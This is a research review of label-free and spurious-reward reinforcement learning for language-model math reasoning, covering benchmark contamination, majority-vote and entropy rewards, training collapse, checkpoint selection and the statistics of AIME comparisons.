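Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem's text, and Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. The table gives this percentage for more models and tests. LiveMathBench is a set of newer problems, used here in its May 2025 version.

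| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 32.0 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Before any further training, and with 16 sampled attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 when it saw each whole problem and 14.2% when it saw only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, the same truncation lowered its score from 6.9% to zero. Few AIME problems can be solved from less than half their text, so most of the model's AIME 2024 score probably came from memory.

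The completion test can err in both directions. Llama-3.1-8B completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of their text. Those problems are newer than the model, so some endings are easy to guess. A model can also fail to complete a problem it has memorized. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained further from Qwen3-8B-Base, completed only 5.8% of MATH-500 problems, against 32.0% for the base model. The extra training may have changed how the model responds to a partial problem more than it changed what the model remembers.

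The chat template also suppresses recall. When shown only 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template and 20.2% with it. Training that helps a base model cope with the template could therefore restore its recall of stored answers as well as its ordinary problem-solving, even if the training problems are not on the test.

### Newly generated arithmetic

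To get problems that no model could have stored, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It starts with integers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, then joins shorter expressions at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

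A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give it almost nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead. If a is the model's answer, b the right one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

For the problem above, an answer of 8586 gets a reward of 0.9998, although it leaves out the middle term, and an answer of 8600 gets 0.499. The results are averages of this reward, so they measure how close answers are to correct rather than the share that are correct.

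Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, with separate experiments for five-step and ten-step problems. They compared four rewards:

| Reward | How it works | Result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The graded formula | Steady improvement, past the untrained model's best of 16 attempts |
| Random | 1 or 0 with equal probability | Unstable, with little or no gain |
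| Wrong majority | 1 for matching a majority answer known to be wrong | Unstable, with little or no gain |
| Inverted | High for wrong answers, low for right ones | Rapid collapse |

The small gains from the random and wrong-majority rewards on five-step problems mostly vanished on ten-step ones. The pattern was similar with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, except that even the correct reward did not raise the model above its best of 16 attempts.

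Wu and colleagues did not test an ordinary majority vote or a confidence reward on these problems. The wrong-majority reward is a poor substitute for a majority vote because it leaves out every problem on which the vote is right. Their finding that only correct rewards gave steady gains therefore doesn't extend to TTRL, RENT or Intuitor.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains Qwen's gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500. But RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in the skill it tests as well as in being newer. It tests whether a model can carry out a long calculation without error, whereas the hard part of a competition problem is usually finding a method. A model can be strong at one and weak at the other, and random rewards might fail on ten-step arithmetic because the model has no reliable method for them to reinforce. Mao and colleagues'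 finding of gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic also counts against the conclusion.

### Recall inside the trained model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for stored answers in the model's internal workings. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. Part of its evidence is perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The paper interprets the pattern in Qwen as a shortcut from question to stored answer that forms at the expense of general language modelling.

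The researchers then put the original weights back into part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model and tested it again. Accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they had classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. Accuracy on a similar group of Minerva questions fell from 88% to 72%, while accuracy on the LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70%.

A more selective experiment better indicates how much recall matters. The researchers used a detector to flag prompts that seemed to trigger stored answers, and halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 for those prompts only. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. With the intervention, the model no longer answered 19 of the 128 correctly. The detector flagged nothing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

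This is causal evidence that recall contributed to the gain, but it covers only 15% of the newly solved questions. The other answers may depend on memory spread across more of the network, as the paper suggests, or may not depend on memory at all. The paper's definition of a leaked question doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it includes any question that went from wrong to right. The untrained model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 group in the weight experiment, so it could evidently solve many of the questions it was counted as failing when conditions were slightly different. Minerva is also an odd choice for a contaminated test. The researchers picked it because scores on it rose so much, but Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Qwen had memorized it.

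### Familiar tasks without stored answers

*Mirage or Method?* attributes such gains to the model's fit to the task, measured by pass@k, whether or not the model has memorized the answers. To separate fit from memorization, the researchers looked for problems that a model can often solve but has not seen. They found such problems in Operation, one of five categories in the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench. Given 80% of a problem's text, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest exactly for any Operation problem, but both solved many of the problems when given several attempts. For contrast, the researchers also used SynLogic, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles that both models nearly always fail.

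Unlike Wu and colleagues, they tested label-free rewards on these problems. One was a majority vote and the other was entropy minimisation, which is closely related to RENT. They trained the models on separate problems, which for both logic tests were easy SynLogic puzzles. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation | Llama, SynLogic |
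|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct labels | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 |
| Entropy minimisation | 70.8 | 67.2 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 0.8 |
| Incorrect labels | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |

Both label-free rewards raised both models' scores on Operation, so such gains do not require contamination. But incorrect labels did slightly better than the majority vote, and random rewards came within about 3 points of it, so the vote itself may have contributed nothing to the gains on this test. Entropy minimisation beat incorrect labels by 6.4 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Llama. The scores are consistent with a test of 250 problems and one answer per problem, in which case these differences would have a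 standard error of about 4 points.

The evidence for voting is better on MATH-500, where it beat random rewards by about 11 points or more on both models. The Llama result is more useful because that model family shows little sign of having memorized the test. Voting raised Llama's score by 5.2 points and correct labels raised it by 6.1, while random rewards lowered it by 5.7. This pattern is hard to explain by recall.

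SynLogic shows where label-free training stops working. Training with correct labels raised Qwen's score by 41 points, while training on its own voted answers raised it by about one. A model that gets 1.5% of answers right will almost never vote for the right one, so its votes provide few correct answers to train on. This explanation does not depend on memorization. Qwen's score of 10.2% with random rewards is harder to explain, since neither contamination nor a good fit to the task predicts it.

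The paper's explanation also has exceptions. It puts Counterfactual, another KOR-Bench category, in the same class as Operation, with a good fit and no contamination, but voting lowered Qwen's score there from 17.2% to 16.3% and Llama's from 86.4% to 83.2%. Stored answers raise pass@k, so a contaminated test also looks like a familiar task. On MATH-500, the two explanations lead to nearly the same predictions for Qwen. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi regard the cause of the spurious-reward gains as an open question.

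### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

A simpler check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on exams from before and after its release. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this when they re-tested the gold-label models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain over base | AIME 2025 | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.7 | – | 8.7 | – |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
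| LIMR | 30.7 | 10.0 | 7.8 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 0.1 |

They describe the loss of the LIMR and Oat-Zero gains as a troubling sign of overfitting. It may be, but with only 30 problems a year, chance can have a large effect on scores. By the earlier calculations for AIME problems in general, the standard error of a gain on one exam is about 4.4 to 6.6 points, so the standard error of a difference between gains on two exams is about 6 to 9 points. LIMR gained 10.9 points more on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one, which is less than two standard errors.

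The exams may also differ in difficulty, and Hochlehnert and colleagues call AIME 2025 the more challenging one. The base model, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 12 points lower on it, so the drop in the trained models' scores is not by itself evidence against the training.

A large drop in score from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 can't by itself establish contamination in Qwen, because the 2025 problems may be harder. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which showed little sign of contamination, also fell by more than nine tenths, from 5.4% to 0.4% (26 and 2 correct answers out of 480). Given only 60% of the text of the 2024 problems, it scored 0.4%, so it probably had not memorized their answers. Qwen's results on partial prompts are much stronger evidence of contamination than its drop in score.

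Some gains persisted on the newer exam. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B with gold labels, scored 16.4 points above its base model on AIME 2024 and 15.7 points above it on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR, which started from a small DeepSeek model, gained 8.3 and 8.0 points on the same two exams.

### Label-free results on newer exams

The most direct evidence comes from recent exams given to models trained without labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 base models with a majority-vote reward on a separate set of mathematics problems. They then tested the models on AIME and on the February 2025 round of HMMT, with 32 answers per problem. The HMMT scores are consistent with a test of 30 problems.

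| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.25 → 6.88 | 0.24 → 4.17 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.02 → 11.35 | 3.44 → 7.92 | 0.52 → 1.15 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.83 → 16.15 | 7.29 → 13.96 | 1.46 → 2.92 |

Qwen3 came out in April 2025, shortly after both 2025 contests, so its developers could have collected the problems. Wu and colleagues' completion test found no sign of this for AIME 2025, but clear signs for AIME 2024. The three models' average gains from voting were nearly the same on both exams, at 5.1 points on AIME 2024 and 5.0 on AIME 2025. If recall were behind these gains, they should have been larger on the 2024 exam.

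On HMMT the gains were tiny. The largest model went from 14 correct answers out of 960 (1.5%) to 28 (2.9%). It could have improved more, since the same model scored 10.6% when trained with gold labels.

A gain on unseen problems can still come from a baseline that was measured too low, however. Wu and colleagues measured 12.5% on AIME 2024 and 8.5% on AIME 2025 for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, averaging 16 answers per problem. Both scores are slightly higher than the model's scores after majority-vote training. The majority-vote run in the JURY-RL paper, in which Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on separate problems, also has a low baseline. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 1.7% to 4.2%, or from 8 to 20 correct answers out of 480, but Wu and colleagues got 7.9% from the untrained model by leaving out the chat template. In both cases, a better prompt would have raised the score at least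 as much as the training did.

Training on the exam questions themselves has a larger effect. In the TTRL-Guard study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.6% on AIME 2025 after plain TTRL on those questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 7.3% for the model without this training. The model was released before the exam, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. A badly chosen prompt is also unlikely to explain the 8.3-point difference, because instruct models are less sensitive to the template. The gain is about three standard errors for these 30 questions. Voting can therefore improve a model's answers even to new questions, if the model trains on them.

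AIME 2026 is the first AIME that Qwen3 cannot have seen. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses it to compare a zero-label method with ordinary supervised training. The zero-label method takes its reward from the critic, the component of the training algorithm PPO that normally predicts how well an answer will score. With eight answers per problem, the zero-label runs averaged 22.1% and the supervised runs 22.5%. In a separate evaluation with 16 answers per problem, the zero-label model solved 40% of the problems at least once and the supervised model 50%.

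That second gap is three problems. Even if the supervised model solved every problem the other did, plus three more, two equally good models would still differ by three problems a quarter of the time through chance alone. The near-tie in the averages is encouraging for the zero-label method on this exam, but comparing two trained models does not measure how much either gained from training.

Testing a trained model on exams from both before and after its release gives more information than testing it on a new exam alone. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test separately on the AIME exams of 2024, 2025 and 2026, with 16 answers per problem. A gain that is equally large in all three years is unlikely to come from memorized answers. With 30 problems a year, though, only a large difference between years could be distinguished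 from chance. Even a large difference might reflect a change in difficulty, and ruling that out would require a comparison with a model family that had not seen the older exams. Comparisons between model families are still rare. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

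## Side-by-side runs with and without labels

A starting score that is too low inflates a before-and-after gain, but it does not affect the difference between two training runs that share the same starting model, problems, prompt and software. That difference reflects only the reward and chance. It measures how much correct answers add to training, but not what either model has learned. For example, two models that have learned only to put their answers in a box would also score about the same.

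The gap in points between label-free and gold-label training is a safer measure than the share of the gold-label gain, because the share depends on the model's starting score. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collected such shares from earlier papers. Intuitor's average score on GSM8K and MATH-500 was 3.3 points below that of gold-label training on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9 points below on Qwen2.5-3B. Yet its share of the gold-label gain was 95% for the smaller model and 76% for the larger one, because the smaller model started at 4.6% and the larger one at 60.9%.

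### Early agreement, later collapse

For *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with gold labels and once with the majority-vote reward. Each training step used 64 problems, with eight solutions per problem. They tested both models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, sampling 32 answers per problem.

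Early in training, majority voting scored as well as training with gold labels on all three tests, or slightly better. Later its scores fell while its reward kept rising, as the model's answers agreed with one another more often but fewer matched the answer key. The gap between the two rewards is therefore close to zero at first and grows later.

Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed it by only about 40 steps. Splitting each batch into 64 small updates made the model collapse within 20 steps, while a single update per batch was the most stable. The model also collapsed sooner with more votes, within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the problems, about 265 steps. Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed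 after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

They also compared five label-free rewards, which failed in different ways.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Probability of the whole solution | Answers became very short |
| Low average entropy, as in RENT | Text became repetitive |
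| High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Text became repetitive |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if every token has probability 0.99, a 10-token solution scores 0.90 and a 100-token solution scores 0.37. Averaging over tokens removes this bias towards short solutions, but a model can raise the average by repeating a phrase, since repeated text is easy to predict.

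The gap is wider for larger models. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues compared training on majority votes with training on gold labels for three Qwen3 base models, using two passes through problems from DAPO-17k. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, AMC, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Gold labels | Gap in points |
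|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 26.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 41.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 44.6 | 8.1 |

Training with gold labels scored higher than training with majority voting on all six tests for all three models. Wang and colleagues say they are aiming for the best checkpoint's performance, so these majority-vote scores probably come from near the peak. If so, stopping before the collapse doesn't close the gap, because gold-label training keeps improving the model after majority voting no longer does.

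### How agreement feeds on itself

He and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by sharpening, meaning that label-free training makes the answers a model already prefers more probable. Let p be the probability that a solution ends in the majority answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty for changing the model's probabilities. The update that best trades the majority-vote reward against this penalty raises p to

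p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In the earlier example, five of eight solutions ended in 12, so we can set p = 0.625. With β = 1, one full update raises p to 0.82, and two more raise it to 0.92 and 0.97. Two of the eight solutions gave 7. If that is the right answer, its probability falls from 0.25 to 0.12, then to 0.05 and 0.02. A real training step moves the probabilities in the same direction, but by less than a full update.

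The argument depends on the assumption that the majority answer to a problem never changes. In that case, Pass@1 would rise to the accuracy of the untrained model's vote and stay there, so the formula explains the rise better than the fall. For scores to fall, something must also turn right votes into wrong ones. In the Qwen3 runs of Wang and colleagues, the votes became less accurate before the scores dropped. Training remained stable when the researchers used the answer key to exclude every problem with a wrong vote. This is good evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse, rather than growing agreement itself.

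### Training on very few problems

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k containing 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Repetition can't be the cause, since the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest.

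The researchers suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's answers to those problems but not the rest of its behaviour. As evidence, they report that the model's probabilities moved about twice as far from their starting values with 512 problems as with 32. But they measured this on each run's own training problems, so it doesn't directly show how much the model changed elsewhere.

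They then made the small set as misleading as they could, picking 32 problems on which a vote among 64 answers chose a wrong answer with more than 40% of the votes. One or two of the 32 votes were right in some early steps, and none were after step 100. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose anyway, which correct votes can't explain. The model may have learned something useful from wrong solutions, or it may only have learned to finish and box its answers, as can happen with random rewards.

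In 25 further runs, He and colleagues trained a model on one MATH-500 problem at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 runs, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its greedy answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In another experiment, they trained on each of six problems for which the most confident solution was usually wrong, and the answers to two problems outside the training changed from wrong to right. The model had also corrected those same two problems when trained on them directly, so their answers were probably easy to change.

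These experiments are too small to give reliable frequencies. Three changes in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 30%. He and colleagues repeated the subset runs with three seeds, and none of the 32-problem runs collapsed while all of the 512-problem runs did. But even if half of all 32-problem runs collapsed, three runs would all be stable one time in eight. The orderly pattern across six subset sizes is unlikely to be pure luck, but it comes from one small model and one reward.

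Other results show that models trained on a small set can still collapse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five instruct models on the test questions themselves. On the 83 AMC questions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which started at 34.3%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 18.5%, both collapsed when trained with RENT's low-entropy reward. Majority voting was much safer, raising the score in 18 of 20 combinations of model and mathematics test, though the other two runs collapsed.

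Both of those failures were on AIME 2025, with models that started at 0.8% and 0.3%. They don't necessarily contradict He and colleagues' results. A model that gives about eight correct answers in 960 attempts will score zero once it settles on a wrong answer to every question. In He and colleagues' run with misleading votes, accuracy on the training problems also fell to zero, while scores on other tests improved. The AIME 2025 scores don't show how those two models did on other questions.

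### Choosing when to stop

When scores rise and then fall, researchers have to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, found that every label-free method they tried eventually collapsed. They stopped each run at its highest accuracy on a validation set. Measuring that accuracy requires correct answers, so they still used labels to choose the model.

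Choosing the checkpoint by its test score also inflates the reported result. If a researcher tests ten equally good checkpoints independently and reports the best, that score will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. With a chance error of 4.8 points, as in the earlier AIME 2024 example with one answer per problem, the best checkpoint would score about 7 points too high. Using 32 answers per problem would cut the chance error for a fixed exam to about 1 point and the inflation to about 1.5 points.

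Choosing the gold-label run's stopping point in the same way removes part of this bias from the comparison. Zhang and colleagues say they ended the gold-label runs where accuracy levelled off and the label-free runs at their peak, which gives the label-free runs a slightly better chance of a lucky score. They report no scores for runs that only got worse, including all their label-free runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averages over the successful runs therefore show what the method achieves when it works.

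Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of steps in advance, or by choosing the checkpoint on separate labelled problems and counting those among the labels the method uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues report the last checkpoint, on the grounds that someone using the method wouldn't know when the decline begins, so their 18 gains for majority voting don't involve this kind of selection. The reward keeps rising throughout the decline, so it can't be used to detect it.

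He and colleagues use the collapse as a diagnostic. Across seven models, those that took more steps of majority-vote training to collapse also gained more from gold labels. With settings chosen to hasten it, the collapse came after 14 to 195 steps, so the test takes little compute. The researchers present the test as needing no labels, but they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with those the correct answers would give, a percentage that can't be computed without an answer key.

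### Wrong votes in a large batch

Wilson and colleagues argue that the sharpening argument misses how training works because it considers one problem at a time, while every problem in a batch changes the same parameters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with gold labels and once with majority votes, using the same 256 problems at each step in both runs and 16 solutions per problem. Two updates computed from the same solutions can differ only because of problems where the majority vote is wrong.

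An update changes each parameter by some amount, so it has a length and a direction. A hundred updates of equal length add up to an update a hundred times as long if they share a direction, but only about ten times as long if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues found that the updates from gold labels on different problems partly shared a direction, while the errors from wrong votes were no more aligned with each other than updates from a random reward were. The useful part of the update therefore grows faster than the errors as the batch gets larger.

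They compared the directions of updates using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two gold-label updates from separate halves of the first batch had a cosine of 0.61. A majority-vote update from one half and a gold-label update from the other had a cosine of 0.60. After they corrected for the random choice of problems, the estimated cosine between the majority-vote and gold-label updates was 0.999, with a 95% interval from 0.965 to 1.043. Results were similar for the four other models they examined, two of them from the Llama family.

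The model can improve on a problem even when the majority vote is wrong because, by the researchers' estimate, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it at practical batch sizes. The first batch included 76 problems where the vote was wrong but some solutions were right. For 82% of them, the majority-vote update still made correct solutions more likely.

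On this account, whether the errors follow a pattern matters more than how many there are. In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reversing a random 20% of the gold rewards left the direction of the update unchanged. Reversing 20% by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, lowered the corrected cosine to 0.29. A confidence reward also favours the same kind of solution on every problem, and Intuitor's corrected cosine was below 1 on every model.

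However, the cosine at the start of training does not predict the final score. Intuitor's cosine was lowest on Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.54, yet in Zhao and colleagues' runs on that model, Intuitor matched training with gold labels on MATH-500 and beat it on GSM8K.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different lengths of training. Wilson and colleagues report results after 20 steps, whereas He and colleagues trained for hundreds. Small errors that hardly affect one step can accumulate over many. Wilson and colleagues found that over nine steps the combined error grew slightly faster than it would have if each step's error were unrelated to the others, but far more slowly than the combined gold-label update. Wang and colleagues' experiment, which left out wrong votes, suggests that this accumulation eventually matters.

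One result still fits the batch-level account badly. Wilson and colleagues expect training to go wrong when a model revisits the same problems until their errors add up. But the model trained by He and colleagues revisited 32 problems 600 times, and its scores on other tests rose even though nearly every vote was wrong.

### Which answer a problem settles on

Two papers from November 2026 examine how the vote on a single problem goes wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues separate two causes: the sample of solutions may be unlucky, or the model's most probable answer may be wrong. Drawing more samples makes the vote more consistent, which helps with the first cause but not the second. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each solution is right with probability 0.6. The vote is then wrong about 13% of the time with 31 solutions and about 2% with 101. If each solution is right with probability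 0.4, the vote is wrong 87% of the time with 31 solutions and 98% with 101.

He and colleagues' figures show the same limit. The vote of untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right on 38.4% of questions with 32 samples and on 37.3% with 1,024. (They name the test as AIME 2024, but the scores after training listed beside these figures match TTRL's results on AMC.)

If two answers are almost equally likely at the start, which one wins can depend on luck. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. They trained on one question at a time and considered it settled when one letter reached a probability of 95%. In longer runs, 1,792 questions settled this way, and none of their answers changed afterwards.

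In the simplest version of their theory, the runner-up wins if random variation in the early votes exceeds the leader's initial advantage. The runner-up wins 16% of the time when that advantage is one standard deviation of the variation, and 2% of the time when it is two. In a real network, an update to one answer also shifts the others, and this formula predicts the outcomes poorly. A simulation that includes these shifts did much better. Using only measurements made before training, it predicted the winners more accurately than a regression that Hwang and colleagues fitted to the outcomes.

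Hwang and colleagues also trained on up to 64 questions together. In sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions, compared with a predicted 83% for training on each question alone. This supports Wilson and colleagues' claim that other problems affect the outcome, and it contradicts the assumption that the first majority always wins. The percentages do not describe ordinary tests, because Hwang and colleagues left out questions on which the model was already nearly certain. They also did not study long mathematical solutions.

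If the same thing happens on mathematics problems, it adds to the variation between training runs. Suppose that on 10 of the 30 questions in an AIME exam, the right answer and a wrong one start out equally likely, and training settles on one of them independently for each question. Chance in training would then give the final score a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, even if each trained model always gave the same answers.

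### New answers or a firmer choice

Pass@1 can rise because a model finds right answers that used to lose the majority vote, or because it gives its usual answer more consistently. Comparing single-answer accuracy with majority-vote accuracy helps tell these apart. Wilson and colleagues made this comparison on MATH-500 after 20 steps, with 64 answers per problem. Here maj@1 is single-answer accuracy, so it corresponds to Pass@1.

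| Score | Gain from majority votes, in points | Gain from gold labels, in points |
|---|---|---|
| maj@1 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| maj@64 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Label-free training achieved nine tenths of the gold-label gain in single-answer accuracy (Pass@1), but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. Most of its Pass@1 gain therefore came from problems that the base model could already solve by majority vote, which was right on 74.7% of problems before any training. Training with gold labels also made the model give its existing majority answers more often, but it changed the majority answer on many more problems than label-free training did.

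Unreadable answers account for some of the difference between the two rows. At the start, the grading program could extract an answer from only 67% of responses to the training problems. An unreadable response counts as wrong in maj@1 but is left out of the vote in maj@64, so learning to box an answer raises maj@1 and may leave maj@64 unchanged. This can't be the whole explanation, because the readable share in the gold-label run was only 75% at step 20, while maj@1 on the hardest problems had doubled in the majority-vote run, from 18.5% to 37.4%.

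The small gain in the vote is probably real. Its 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.7 points. The gain is concentrated in the 134 problems of the highest difficulty level, where maj@64 rose by 8.2 points, or about 11 of the net gain of about 13 problems on the whole test. The base model's vote was wrong on 66 of these hard problems, and after training it was right on 13 of the 66. The model had not practised them, apart from one that also appeared in the training set and two close matches. Drawing new samples can by itself turn a wrong vote into a right one. This happened on 4 of 55 problems between two halves of the trained model's samples. The difference between 13 of 66 and 4 of 55 is about two standard errors.

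Wilson and colleagues trained a second model with each reward and tested all four models at step 10 on the hard problems. The two gold-label models scored 58.5% and 59.5% at maj@64, and the two majority-vote models scored 54.5% and 53.7%. They describe the gold-label advantage as smaller than the spread between seeds, but these figures show the opposite. Still, with only two runs per reward, both models trained with one reward would outscore both trained with the other by chance one time in three.

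Other evidence indicates a mixture of the two effects. Wang, Wang and colleagues recorded which MATH-500 problems the initial vote had solved, then tracked them as the models trained on the test with a variant of majority voting. With training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of these problems and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all of them, and both models also solved a few others. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, He and colleagues extend TTRL's earlier comparison with the untrained model's vote, using 1,024 answers per question. That vote was right on 50.8% of questions, while single answers after TTRL were right on 68.1%, but the model had again trained on the test questions.

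Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. At step 10 of Wilson and colleagues' runs, pass@64 on the hard problems averaged 86.2% with majority votes and 85.5% with gold labels, so gold labels gave the model no visible advantage in the range of problems it could solve at least once. This comparison is between trained models, so it doesn't show whether either could solve more problems than the base model.

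A rise in pass@k over the starting model can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards, including one that depended only on length and was higher for shorter solutions. The table gives their averages over six mathematics tests.

| Reward | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 58.3 |
| Gold labels | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Low average entropy, as in RENT | 55.7 | 68.6 |
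| Short solutions | 63.1 | 73.8 |

Rewarding brevity worked as well as rewarding correct answers and raised pass@10 by more than 15 points. The model was using its long "thinking" mode with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that shorter solutions did better because they ended before the limit. A model can fail all ten attempts at a problem because it reaches the limit each time, so a gain in pass@k is evidence of new ability only if the limit is long enough for the untrained model to finish.
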